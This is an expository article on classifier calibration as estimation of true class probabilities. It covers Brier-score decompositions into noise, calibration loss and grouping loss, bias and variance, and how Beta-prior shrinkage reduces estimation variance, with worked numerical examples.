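# Calibration as Estimation of True Class Probabilities, and How Bayesian Methods Reduce the Variance of the Estimate

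## What it means for predicted probabilities to be right

A probabilistic classifier takes the recorded features of a case and returns an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the case belongs to a particular class. For example, it might estimate the probability that an email is spam or that a patient's ovarian tumour is cancerous. Most classifiers are built by using a statistical or machine-learning method to fit a formula to a training sample, a collection of past cases whose classes are known. People then act on the estimates, for instance by filtering the email or referring the patient to a cancer surgeon. The best-known property such estimates can have is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if 30% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 30% belong to the class, and likewise for every other probability it assigns.

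The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that compares 123 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. Fifteen of those forecasts were between 40% and 49%, and rain fell after 8 of them, or 53%, so forecasts in that range were slightly too low. A dry day after an 80% forecast does not make the forecast wrong, because the forecast concerns a long run of similar days. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of a 0.7 prediction. For a single case, the prediction is always off by 0.3 or 0.7, because the case either belongs to the class or does not. But if seven out of ten such cases belong to the class, the prediction matches the observed frequency exactly.

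Predicted probabilities are right in a fairly weak sense if they agree with observed frequencies. In a stricter sense, a predicted probability is right if it equals the true probability for a case with those features, and its error is the difference between the two. A classifier that learns from few cases produces noisy estimates of the true probability. Bayesian methods are meant to reduce that noise by combining the data with prior assumptions and averaging over the possibilities that remain. Judging whether they succeed requires a definition of the true probability.

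### The true class-probability function

Write X for the recorded features of a case, x for the particular values they take, and Y for the class, with Y = 1 if the case belongs to it and Y = 0 if not. The true class-probability function is

$$p(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid X = x),$$

the share of cases with features x that belong to the class, in the population the data come from. The population is part of the definition. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026), a paper on medical classifiers, accordingly starts from a population of patient encounters in a specified setting, and only then asks the classifier to match the probability of each diagnosis given the patient's information. Among patients at a specialist cancer centre, the cancer rate for a given x may be quite different from the rate among patients at a family doctor's practice.

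The definition also depends on the choice of features. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, point out that a person's risk under a prediction model is the probability of the event among people with the same predictor values, so a different set of predictors gives a different group and a different risk. The mathematician Richard von Mises gave an old example from life insurance. Among 40-year-old men who had passed a medical examination and bought a policy, 1.1% would die within the year. The rate is lower when 40-year-old women are included, yet each of those men belongs to the combined group as much as to the group of men. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Stern (2012), in *Individual Risk*, traces it to John Venn in 1866.

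Stern also describes a comparison of three methods for predicting death in hospital among intensive-care patients. The three were about equally well calibrated and about equally good at separating patients who died from patients who lived, but a scatter plot of two of them showed the same patients receiving very different predicted risks. Stern attributes such disagreement to the different predictors in each method. That is surely part of the cause, but a scatter plot cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the predictors and how much from error in fitting the two formulas.

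The true probability given a set of features is the average of the true probabilities given those features and any additional ones, weighted by how often each case occurs. Suppose that 30% of patients with features x have a disease, and that a new blood test comes back positive for half of them. If the rate is 50% among the positives and 10% among the negatives, the average is still 30%, which remains the correct probability given x alone. Dawid (2014) makes the same point about forecasters in *On Individual Risk*. On the days when a forecaster with little information correctly gives 40%, the correct forecasts of a better-informed colleague will vary but average 40%. With enough information they might all be 0 or 1, as they might for a coin toss if somebody knew the motion of every molecule involved. A true probability of 0.3 is therefore compatible with a fully deterministic world, because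 it reflects the uncertainty that remains given the recorded features.

### Three standards

Let f(x) be the predicted probability, the classifier's estimate of p(x). Suppose a population consists of four equally common groups, A to D, that the recorded features distinguish. The true probabilities of belonging to the class are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively, so 40% of all cases belong to the class.

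The weakest standard asks the predictions to be correct on average:

$$E[f(X)] = P(Y = 1).$$

In the example the average prediction has to be 0.4. Calibration asks for more, namely that the class rate match the prediction among the cases that receive it:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q \text{ that the classifier outputs.}$$

The strongest standard requires the right answer for each set of features:

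$$f(x) = p(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Four classifiers for the example population show how the standards come apart.

| Classifier | A | B | C | D | Correct on average | Calibrated | Correct for every x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | yes | no | no |
| Constant | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | yes | yes | no |
| Paired | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | yes | yes | no |
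| Exact | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | yes | yes | yes |

If f equals p for every x, then f is calibrated. The cases that receive a given prediction q may have different features, but the class rate is q for each set of features, so it is also q across all of these cases. Tasche (2021) proves this formally in *Calibrating sufficiently*. Calibration in turn implies correctness on average. If the class rate equals the prediction at every value of q, then averaging over all cases makes the overall class rate equal the average prediction.

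The converses of both implications are false. The reversed classifier has the right average but is not calibrated, since only one in ten of the cases to which it assigns 0.7 belongs to the class. The constant and paired classifiers are calibrated but not correct for every x, because calibration depends only on the overall class rate among cases with the same prediction, and the probabilities of those cases can differ. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, prove that sorting cases into sets by any function of their features and predicting the class rate within each set gives a calibrated classifier. A typical problem therefore has infinitely many calibrated classifiers, from the constant one up to p(x) itself. Even the four-group population has twelve, and only one is correct for every x.

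If a classifier predicts 0.4 for everyone, a doctor who treats patients with a predicted risk above 30% will treat the whole population, and a doctor whose threshold is 50% will treat nobody. Neither can use the prediction to tell a patient in group A from a patient in group D, whose risk is seven times higher. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, prove that decisions based on a calibrated model are never worse than treating everyone or treating no one, on a measure that weighs correct treatments against unnecessary ones. The constant classifier meets this guarantee without improving on those two policies, since they are the only ones it can produce.

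Van Calster and colleagues call these standards mean, moderate and strong calibration. Between mean and moderate they add weak calibration, which requires that a logistic curve fitted to the outcomes against the predictions show no general over- or underestimation and no tendency for predictions to be too extreme or not extreme enough. They regard strong calibration as utopian. A modeller would need to get every curve and interaction in the formula right, and trying to do so encourages over-complicated models that fit the quirks of the sample. Strong calibration is also very hard to check. In one of their simulations, four predictors with three values each gave 81 combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations contained a single person, whose observed rate could only be 0 or 1. With 10,000 patients for development and another 10,000 for checking, the observed rates still did not match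 the predictions. They matched almost perfectly at 10 million. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that modellers should aim for moderate calibration.

That is a good argument against demanding exact equality with p(x). It has less force against asking how close a classifier comes. The natural measure is the squared error from the truth,

$$E\big[(f(X) - p(X))^2\big],$$

the average squared gap between predicted and true probability. It is zero only if every prediction equals the true probability, and it splits into parts, one of which measures miscalibration. Closeness matters in practice, too. Van Calster and colleagues compared a badly calibrated model, a corrected version of it that met the moderate standard, and the true model, and the true model supported the best decisions.

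With two classes, one probability determines the other, so the calibration formula above is enough. With more classes, calibration has weaker and stronger forms. Confidence calibration checks only the class with the highest predicted probability, class-wise calibration checks each class separately, and full multiclass calibration requires all the predicted probabilities together to match the observed mix of classes. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a three-class example that passes the two weaker tests but fails the full one. When the predicted probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the true rates are 0, 0.7 and 0.3, and errors in other cases cancel these out in the weaker tests. Even full calibration allows large errors at individual values of x, as *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes.

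### Whether a single event has a true probability

Some statisticians distrust the phrase "true probability". In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) argued that a forecast is rarely an estimate of an objective probability and is better treated as an estimate of the event itself, which will turn out to be 0 or 1. Harry Roberts had proposed in 1968 that the true probability of rain on a given day is the long-run frequency of rain on all days identical to it in every relevant respect. Dawid doubted that anyone could pick out such days in practice, or that different forecasters would agree on the choice. In 2014 he wrote that nobody should grade his forecasts as estimates of objective individual risks, because he believed no such risks exist.

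A similar objection has come up in debates over whether risk scores treat social groups fairly. Some writers hold that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone who receives it. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) replies that these writers infer one person's probability from a group's rate without justifying that step.

None of this affects p(x), which is a rate in a population and not a property of one case. Writing p(x) = 0.3 means that 30% of the cases with features x belong to the class. Roberts needed days that were identical in every relevant respect, but p(x) requires only cases with the same recorded features, which anyone with the records can pick out. Dawid's later paper also leads to p(x), by a different argument. If a forecaster knows only each offender's category on a nine-category scale of violence risk, the only forecasts that pass Dawid's strictest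 calibration test are the actual reoffending rates in the nine categories, which are the values of p(x).

The definition leaves the choice of features open, and a person can still object that the rate among people like them is not their own probability. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably from data on women with the same genetic mutation. In his view she could rightly call that her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on the description the doctors had chosen. He adds that even a fixed description does not settle the number, since two mortality tables can give different death rates for the same kind of person. The tables may cover different populations, in which case p(x) itself differs, or they may use different samples from the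 same population, in which case p(x) is the same and at least one table's estimate is inaccurate.

### The vocabulary of estimation

A finite sample almost never reveals p(x) exactly, so classifiers estimate it. An estimator is any rule that turns a sample into a guess at an unknown quantity. Its bias is the gap between its average guess over many samples and the true value, and its variance is the scatter of its guesses around their own average. Suppose a researcher repeatedly draws ten cases from group B, where the true probability is 0.3, and each time reports the share in the class. She might get 0.2 once and 0.5 another time. Her reports average 0.3, so the estimator has no bias, but its variance is high. An estimator that always answers 0.4 has no variance but a bias of 0.1. Variance generally falls as samples grow. Barreñada and colleagues found that the scatter of individual cancer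 risk estimates shrank considerably when they raised the training sample from 400 patients to 10,000.

Bayesian methods use probability distributions to describe what is unknown. The prior is the distribution over the possible values of p(x) before seeing the data, and the posterior is the distribution after updating on the data. Dawid's 1982 paper has a simple case, in which the prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After r events in n cases, the mean of the posterior is (r + 1)/(n + 2). Two events in ten cases give 0.25, compared with a raw share of 0.2. The prior pulls the estimate towards one half, an effect that statisticians call shrinkage. Machine-learning papers, including Tasche's, often call p(x) itself the "posterior class probability", which can confuse newcomers because "posterior" there does not refer to uncertainty about p(x).

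Recalibration means adjusting a trained classifier's probabilities using a second labelled sample. For example, if it rains on only 20% of the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, the user reads 30% as 20%. With enough labelled cases, recalibration would turn the reversed classifier in the table into the exact one, because the reversed classifier gives each wrong probability to only one group. Recalibration would leave the constant classifier at 0.4.

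## How squared error splits into parts

Nobody can compute the squared error from the truth directly, because p(x) is unknown in any real problem. What a researcher can observe is whether each case turned out to belong to the class. The Brier score uses these outcomes in place of the true probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0-or-1 outcome:

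$$\text{BS}(f) = E\big[(f(X) - Y)^2\big].$$

A score of 0 is perfect, and a classifier that answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The score comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a short paper from the U.S. Weather Bureau. Brier wanted a score that a forecaster could not improve by "hedging", that is, by announcing something other than what he believed. One of the paper's examples has ten rain forecasts, and rain fell after three of them. A forecaster who cannot tell one day from another does best by saying 30% every day, which scores 0.21. Saying 20% every day scores 0.22, and flatly ruling out rain every day scores 0.30. The actual forecasts varied from day to day and scored just under 0.10. (Brier added up the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so the original figures are twice as large.)

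### Noise and squared error

The Brier score equals the squared error from the truth plus a quantity that does not depend on the classifier. To see why, take all the cases with the same features x. They share the same f(x) and the same p(x), and only Y varies among them. Adding and subtracting p(x) inside the square gives

$$(f - Y)^2 = (f - p)^2 + 2(f - p)(p - Y) + (p - Y)^2.$$

Now average over these cases. The term (f − p)² is the same for all of them. The middle term disappears, because a share p of the cases have Y = 1 and so p − Y averages to zero. The term (p − Y)² equals (1 − p)² for a share p of the cases and p² for the rest, so its average is

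$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Averaging over all values of x then gives

$$\underbrace{E\big[(f(X)-Y)^2\big]}_{\text{Brier score}} = \underbrace{E\big[p(X)(1-p(X))\big]}_{\text{irreducible noise}} + \underbrace{E\big[(f(X)-p(X))^2\big]}_{\text{squared error from the truth}}.$$

In the population from the previous section, four equally common groups have true probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The noise is the average of 0.09, 0.21, 0.25 and 0.21, which is 0.19. The classifier that answers 0.4 for everyone differs from the true probabilities by 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The average squared difference is 0.05, so its Brier score should be 0.19 + 0.05 = 0.24. A direct calculation confirms this. The 40% of cases that belong to the class each contribute 0.6² = 0.36, the other 60% each contribute 0.4² = 0.16, and the average is 0.24.

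The noise is irreducible only for a given set of features. In the blood test example, the noise is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 before the test. Once doctors know the result, it is the average of 0.5 × 0.5 and 0.1 × 0.9, which is 0.17. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the new probabilities, 0.5 and 0.1, around the original 0.3. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that, in general, when adding features lowers the noise, the same amount becomes reducible error in predictions that ignore those features.

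The same algebra shows why hedging raises the expected penalty. For cases with true probability p, the expected penalty for answering q is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest at q = p. A scoring rule is proper if no answer has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that such rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. The absolute difference between prediction and outcome is not proper. When the true probability is 0.3, the expected penalty under this rule is 0.42 for answering 0.3 and only 0.30 for answering 0. A researcher who ranked classifiers by absolute difference would therefore favour those that round every prediction to 0 or 1.

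The derivation also requires that the prediction for a case not depend on that case's own label. This is true of new cases but not of the training sample. A classifier that memorised its training labels would have a Brier score of 0 on them, which is below the noise, and that score would not indicate its error on new cases.

### Calibration loss and grouping loss

The squared error from the truth splits again by the same method. Let c(x) be the class rate among all cases that receive the same prediction as x:

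$$c(X) = P(Y = 1 \mid f(X)).$$

This rate is the average of p over those cases. If a classifier gives the same prediction to groups A and B, for example, c is 0.2 in both. Writing f − p as (f − c) + (c − p) and squaring gives

$$(f-p)^2 = (f-c)^2 + 2(f-c)(c-p) + (c-p)^2.$$

Among cases with the same prediction, f − c is a fixed number and c − p averages to zero, so the middle term disappears again. What remains is

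$$\underbrace{E\big[(f(X)-p(X))^2\big]}_{\text{squared error from the truth}} = \underbrace{E\big[(f(X)-c(X))^2\big]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{E\big[(c(X)-p(X))^2\big]}_{\text{grouping loss}}.$$

Calibration loss is zero exactly when the classifier is calibrated. Grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases that share a prediction, averaged over the predictions. It is zero when every case with a given prediction has the same true probability.

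| Predictions for A, B, C, D | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Squared error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

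The classifier that answers 0.2 for A and B and 0.6 for C and D is calibrated, but every prediction is off by 0.1, so its squared error of 0.01 is all grouping loss. If it answers 0.1 and 0.7 instead, its predictions are exactly right for A and D and off by 0.2 for B and C, so the mean squared error is 0.02. The class rates in the two pairs are still 0.2 and 0.6, so each prediction misses its class rate by 0.1 and the calibration loss is 0.01. The other 0.01 is still grouping loss. The average Brier penalty is 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.17 for A and B and 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.25 for C and D, so the Brier score is 0.21. This is 0.02 more than the 0.19 expected from predicting the true probabilities, which matches the squared error.

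This overconfident classifier is not calibrated, but its estimates are closer to the truth than those of the calibrated classifier that answers 0.4 for everyone. Calibration loss is therefore a poor basis for ranking classifiers. Foster and Hart (2023) draw the same conclusion about forecasters in *Calibeating*. They argue that a test of expertise should use the Brier score because a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small.

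Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, further split the calibration loss by separating out a part they call adjustment loss. For the Brier score, adjustment loss is the squared difference between the average prediction and the overall class rate, so it measures failure to meet the weakest of the three standards in the previous section. Predicting 0.5 for everyone in the four groups gives an adjustment loss of 0.01, and subtracting 0.1 from every prediction removes it. The overconfident classifier already has the right average, so its adjustment loss is zero and a uniform shift would increase its squared error.

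Kull and Flach credit the meteorologist Allan Murphy with dividing the Brier score into calibration and refinement in 1972. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, proved that every proper score for two-class forecasts splits into calibration and refinement parts. For the Brier score, refinement loss is the average of c(1 − c), which equals the noise plus the grouping loss. Kull and Flach separated the grouping loss from the noise and proved that this separation also holds for every strictly proper score. Tasche uses the names differently, with "calibration loss" for the whole squared error from the true probability and "refinement loss" for the noise alone.

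### What a Brier score reveals

A set of labelled test cases shows the predictions and the outcomes but not p(x). From these a researcher can estimate the Brier score, the calibration loss (with some difficulty, to which a later section returns) and therefore the refinement loss. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, divided the refinement loss further, but into parts that also do without p(x). If π is the overall class rate, the formula is

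$$\text{BS}(f) = \underbrace{E\big[(f(X)-c(X))^2\big]}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{E\big[(c(X)-\pi)^2\big]}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability is another name for calibration loss, so a smaller value is better. Resolution measures how far the class rates at different predictions are from the overall rate. Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that each term is a Brier score or the difference between two Brier scores. In the overconfident classifier's case, always predicting the overall rate of 0.4 scores 0.24, which is the uncertainty. Replacing the classifier's predictions with the class rates 0.2 and 0.6 scores 0.20, so the resolution is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. The classifier itself scores 0.21, so the reliability is 0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01.

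None of this separates the grouping loss from the noise. Suppose that in a second population, A and B both have a true probability of 0.2, and C and D both have 0.6. The classifier that answers 0.2 and 0.6 would have no error there, and the noise would be 0.20. Its Brier score would be 0.20, the same as in the original population, where its squared error is 0.01. The predictions and outcomes would also have the same distribution in both populations, so it would be impossible to tell the populations apart from any amount of such data. Counting outcomes separately in each of the four groups would distinguish them, but with dozens of features, too few cases share each combination of feature values to do this. A Brier score of 0.20 therefore shows only that the squared error is between 0 and 0.20.

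Differences between Brier scores are much more informative. The noise is the same for every classifier evaluated on the same population, so it cancels:

$$\text{BS}(f) - \text{BS}(g) = E\big[(f(X)-p(X))^2\big] - E\big[(g(X)-p(X))^2\big].$$

In the four groups, answering 0.2 and 0.6 instead of 0.4 for everyone lowers both the Brier score and the squared error by 0.04. The researcher can learn this without knowing any true probability. But she can't tell that the squared error fell by 80%, from 0.05 to 0.01, because she doesn't know how much of the Brier score is noise. Most of it is, so the Brier score fell by only a sixth. A small percentage improvement in the Brier score can therefore be a large percentage improvement in the estimates.

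The cancellation requires that both classifiers be scored on the same population. Brier scores of 0.10 at one hospital and 0.15 at another may differ only because outcomes are harder to predict for the second hospital's patients. The classifiers need not use the same features. If one uses age and the other uses age and a blood test, both are functions of age and the blood test, and p(x) in the formula is the probability given those two features. Ziegel adds, in the lecture slides *Proper scoring rules*, that the score must be proper.

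A finite test set only estimates the difference. With 100 test cases from the four groups, the estimated advantage of 0.04 has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of about 0.018, so the better classifier would usually have the lower measured error. The calibrated pairs' advantage over the overconfident pairs is 0.01 with a standard error of 0.009, so the worse classifier would often have the lower measured error. With 1,000 cases, this second standard error falls to about 0.003.

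*Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models* (Nguyen and O'Connor, 2015) compares two standard classifiers, naive Bayes and logistic regression, trained to predict whether a tweet had contained a smiley. The typical gap between prediction and class rate was 0.105 for naive Bayes and 0.041 for logistic regression. Squaring these gaps gives calibration losses of about 0.011 and 0.002. Yet naive Bayes was slightly better at the yes-or-no labels, scoring 73.8% against 72.9% on F-1, a common measure of labelling accuracy. Despite its better calibration, logistic regression was closer to p(x) only if its grouping loss exceeded that of naive Bayes by less than about 0.009. The difference in Brier scores would show whether it did.

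### Log loss and other proper scores

The other common score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does, and the loss is infinite when a prediction of 0 or 1 is wrong. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that Murphy's three-part formula holds for every strictly proper score with any finite number of classes, and Kull and Flach's split into calibration loss, grouping loss and noise is equally general. Log loss changes only the measure of distance, replacing the squared gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In the four groups, the noise under log loss is 0.560, using natural logarithms, and the overconfident classifier scores 0.620.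 Of the excess, 0.033 is calibration loss and 0.027 is grouping loss, whereas the two are equal under the Brier score. Different scores can also rank classifiers differently. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that a forecaster whose calibration loss shrinks to zero under the Brier score also has a vanishing calibration loss under every bounded proper score (which excludes log loss). They find no such agreement about refinement, and construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under another proper score.

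### Bias and variance

Calibration loss and grouping loss describe a single finished classifier. A method such as logistic regression produces a different classifier from each training sample, and the error of the method has a split of its own. Let f_D be the classifier that the method produces from a training sample D, and let f̄(x) be the average of f_D(x) over all the samples it might have received. For a fixed x, write f_D − p as (f_D − f̄) + (f̄ − p), square it, and average over training samples. The gap f̄ − p is fixed and f_D − f̄ averages to zero, so the middle term disappears once more. Averaging over x as well gives

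$$E\big[(f_D(X)-p(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{E\big[(\bar f(X)-p(X))^2\big]}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{E\big[(f_D(X)-\bar f(X))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The expected Brier score of a method is therefore noise plus squared bias plus variance. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (Gruber, 2025) extends this split to strictly proper scores in general.

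Kull and Flach point out that bias and variance are properties of a learning algorithm, while the terms in their own split are properties of a particular model. The two splits divide the same total, but their parts do not correspond. The table shows this with four imaginary methods for the four-group population. In the table, "or" separates two equally likely results, the training sample determines which one occurs, and the two losses are averages over both.

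| Predictions for A, B, C, D | Squared bias | Variance | Calibration loss | Grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Always 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 or 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 or 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |

The methods in the top two rows do not use the sample, so all their error is bias. That bias is entirely grouping loss in one and entirely calibration loss in the other. The method in the bottom row is right on average for every group, so all its error is variance, most of which is grouping loss. One of its two possible classifiers is perfectly calibrated, so a researcher who checked only calibration could miss the effect of a small training sample.

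Averaging several classifiers reduces variance. By the same algebra, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the members minus their variance around the average. For example, the exact classifier and one that always answers 0.4 have squared errors of 0 and 0.05. Their average answers 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55 and has a squared error of 0.0125, half the mean of the two. Both members are calibrated, but their average is not, because its predictions are too close to 0.4. DeGroot and Fienberg warn of this loss when forecasters pool their predictions. Bayesian predictions are also averages, so they can lower squared error while worsening calibration.

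Shrinkage involves a similar trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose we move every prediction from the method in the bottom row of the table a fifth of the way towards 0.4. The variance falls from 0.01 to 0.0064, the squared bias rises from 0 to 0.002, and the total error drops to 0.0084. Moving the predictions halfway lowers the variance further, to 0.0025, but raises the squared bias to 0.0125. The total is then 0.015, which is worse than the 0.01 without shrinkage.

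## Estimating one probability from a finite sample

The simplest estimation problem involves cases of a single kind. Every case has the same features and so the same true probability p. A researcher has seen n of them, k of which belonged to the class, and wants to estimate p. The obvious estimate is the raw frequency k/n. Each case adds a variance of p(1 − p) to the count k, and dividing the count by n divides its variance by n², so the raw frequency has variance

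$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The raw frequency is unbiased, so its expected squared error equals its variance. With ten cases and p = 0.3, the expected squared error is 0.021, so a typical error is about 0.14. The raw frequency can also be far too extreme. If p = 0.1, a sample of ten contains no positives 35% of the time, and the estimate is then 0, as if the event could never happen.

### Shrinking towards a prior

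A Bayesian estimate of p starts from a prior, usually a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). Its mean is a/(a + b), and it concentrates more tightly around that mean as a + b grows. Beta(1,1) treats all values of p as equally plausible, and Beta(2,2) is a broad hump centred on one half. The probability of the observed data is proportional to p^k(1 − p)^(n−k). Multiplying the two gives a density of the same form, so the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean

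$$\hat p = \frac{k+a}{n+a+b}.$$

With a = b = 1 this is the formula (r + 1)/(n + 2) from Dawid's example.

Let m = a + b, let μ = a/m be the prior mean, and let w = n/(n + m). The posterior mean is then a weighted average,

$$\hat p = w\,\frac{k}{n} + (1-w)\,\mu.$$

Only the first term varies from sample to sample, so the variance is w²p(1 − p)/n. The expected value of the estimate is wp + (1 − w)μ, so its bias is (1 − w)(μ − p). The prior therefore multiplies the variance by w² and adds a bias that grows with the distance between p and the prior mean μ.

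With a Beta(2,2) prior and ten cases, the weight w on the observed frequency is 10/14, or about 0.71, and the variance of the estimate falls by roughly half. Whether this reduction outweighs the added bias depends on the true probability p.

| True p | Cases | Squared error of k/n | Variance of posterior mean | Squared bias | Squared error of posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.02100 | 0.01071 | 0.00327 | 0.01398 |
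| 0.05 | 10 | 0.00475 | 0.00242 | 0.01653 | 0.01895 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 0.00210 | 0.00194 | 0.00006 | 0.00200 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.00048 | 0.00044 | 0.00030 | 0.00074 |

Compared with the raw frequency, the prior reduces the error by a third at p = 0.3, but makes it four times as large at p = 0.05 because it pulls the estimate for a rare event towards one half. With 100 cases both effects are small in absolute terms, although the error at p = 0.05 is still more than 1.5 times that of the raw frequency.

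With ten cases, the posterior mean has a smaller error than the raw frequency when p lies between about 0.19 and 0.81. Neither estimator is better for every p, as Balakrishnan (2016) points out for Beta priors in general in *Lecture 10*. Balakrishnan also gives a prior, a = b = √n/2, that makes the error the same for every p. With ten cases this error is 0.0144, whereas the error of the raw frequency ranges from 0 when p is 0 or 1 to 0.025 when p = 0.5. This prior minimises the worst-case error, but if every p is equally likely, the raw frequency has the lower average error from 20 cases upwards.

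Outside knowledge can supply a better prior than one centred on one half. Hardin (2022), in *Baseball and Bayes*, gives students the problem of an amateur batter who will face a major-league pitcher ten times. A barely adequate major-league hitter gets a hit about 20% of the time, and the best career average ever is Ty Cobb's 0.366. One of the suggested priors is Beta(3,17), which has a mean of 0.15. With this prior, three hits in ten give an estimate of 6/30 = 0.20 instead of the observed 0.30. The posterior mean then has a smaller mean squared error than the observed frequency for any true average between 0.051 and 0.365, a range that includes practically every batter.

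### The prior as extra observations

Under a Beta(a, b) prior, the posterior mean equals the raw frequency after adding a imaginary positives and b imaginary negatives to the sample. Beta(2, 2) adds two of each. If p comes from the prior, the imaginary cases reduce the expected squared error by exactly as much as the same number of real cases would.

The proof needs the variance of a Beta distribution. Take Beta(α, β) and let s = α + β. The probability that the next case is positive is the mean, α/s. Seeing that positive would change the distribution to Beta(α + 1, β), so the probability that the case after it is also positive is (α + 1)/(s + 1). The product of the two is the probability of two positives in a row, which is the average of p². Subtracting the squared mean gives

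$$\frac{\alpha(\alpha+1)}{s(s+1)} - \frac{\alpha^2}{s^2} = \frac{1}{s+1}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{s}\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{s}\right).$$

For the posterior, s is n + m, so the posterior variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p \mid k) = \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n+m+1}.$$

With a Beta(2,2) prior, observing three positives in ten samples gives a posterior mean of 0.357 and a posterior variance of 0.0153. The standard deviation falls from 0.22 under the prior to 0.12 under the posterior.

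For the prior, s is m, so its variance is σ² = μ(1 − μ)/(m + 1). The average of p(1 − p) over the prior is μ(1 − μ) − σ², which equals mσ². The squared error of the posterior mean, averaged over the prior, is therefore

$$w^2\,\frac{m\sigma^2}{n} + (1-w)^2\sigma^2 = \frac{nm\sigma^2 + m^2\sigma^2}{(n+m)^2} = \frac{m\sigma^2}{n+m}.$$

When the true probability is drawn from a Beta prior with variance σ² and total pseudo-count m, the raw frequency from n cases has an average squared error of mσ²/n. The posterior mean has an average squared error of mσ²/(n + m), the same as a raw frequency based on m more cases. Under Beta(2,2), m is 4 and σ² is 0.05, so with ten cases these errors are 0.2/10 = 0.020 for the raw frequency and 0.2/14 ≈ 0.0143 for the posterior mean.

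A tutorial for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, instead counts the prior as a − 1 imaginary successes and b − 1 imaginary failures, so a uniform prior adds no cases. This count matches the peak of the posterior, (k + a − 1)/(n + a + b − 2), which equals k/n under a uniform prior. For the posterior mean, which minimises expected squared error, a uniform prior adds two cases.

### Variance as overconfidence

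Suppose a researcher draws ten cases from each of the four groups in the earlier example population. The noise is 0.19, so the raw frequencies have an average squared error of 0.19/10 = 0.019. The true probabilities have a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.05. For a Beta prior, m is the ratio of the noise to this variance, 0.19/0.05 = 3.8. Shrinking each frequency towards 0.4 with m = 3.8 reduces the average squared error to 0.19/13.8, or about 0.0138.

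| Group | True p | Squared error of k/n | Squared error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.0090 | 0.0116 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.0210 | 0.0118 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.0250 | 0.0139 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.0210 | 0.0179 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.0190 | 0.0138 |

Shrinkage improves three groups and harms A, whose raw frequency is already fairly stable and whose true probability is far from 0.4.

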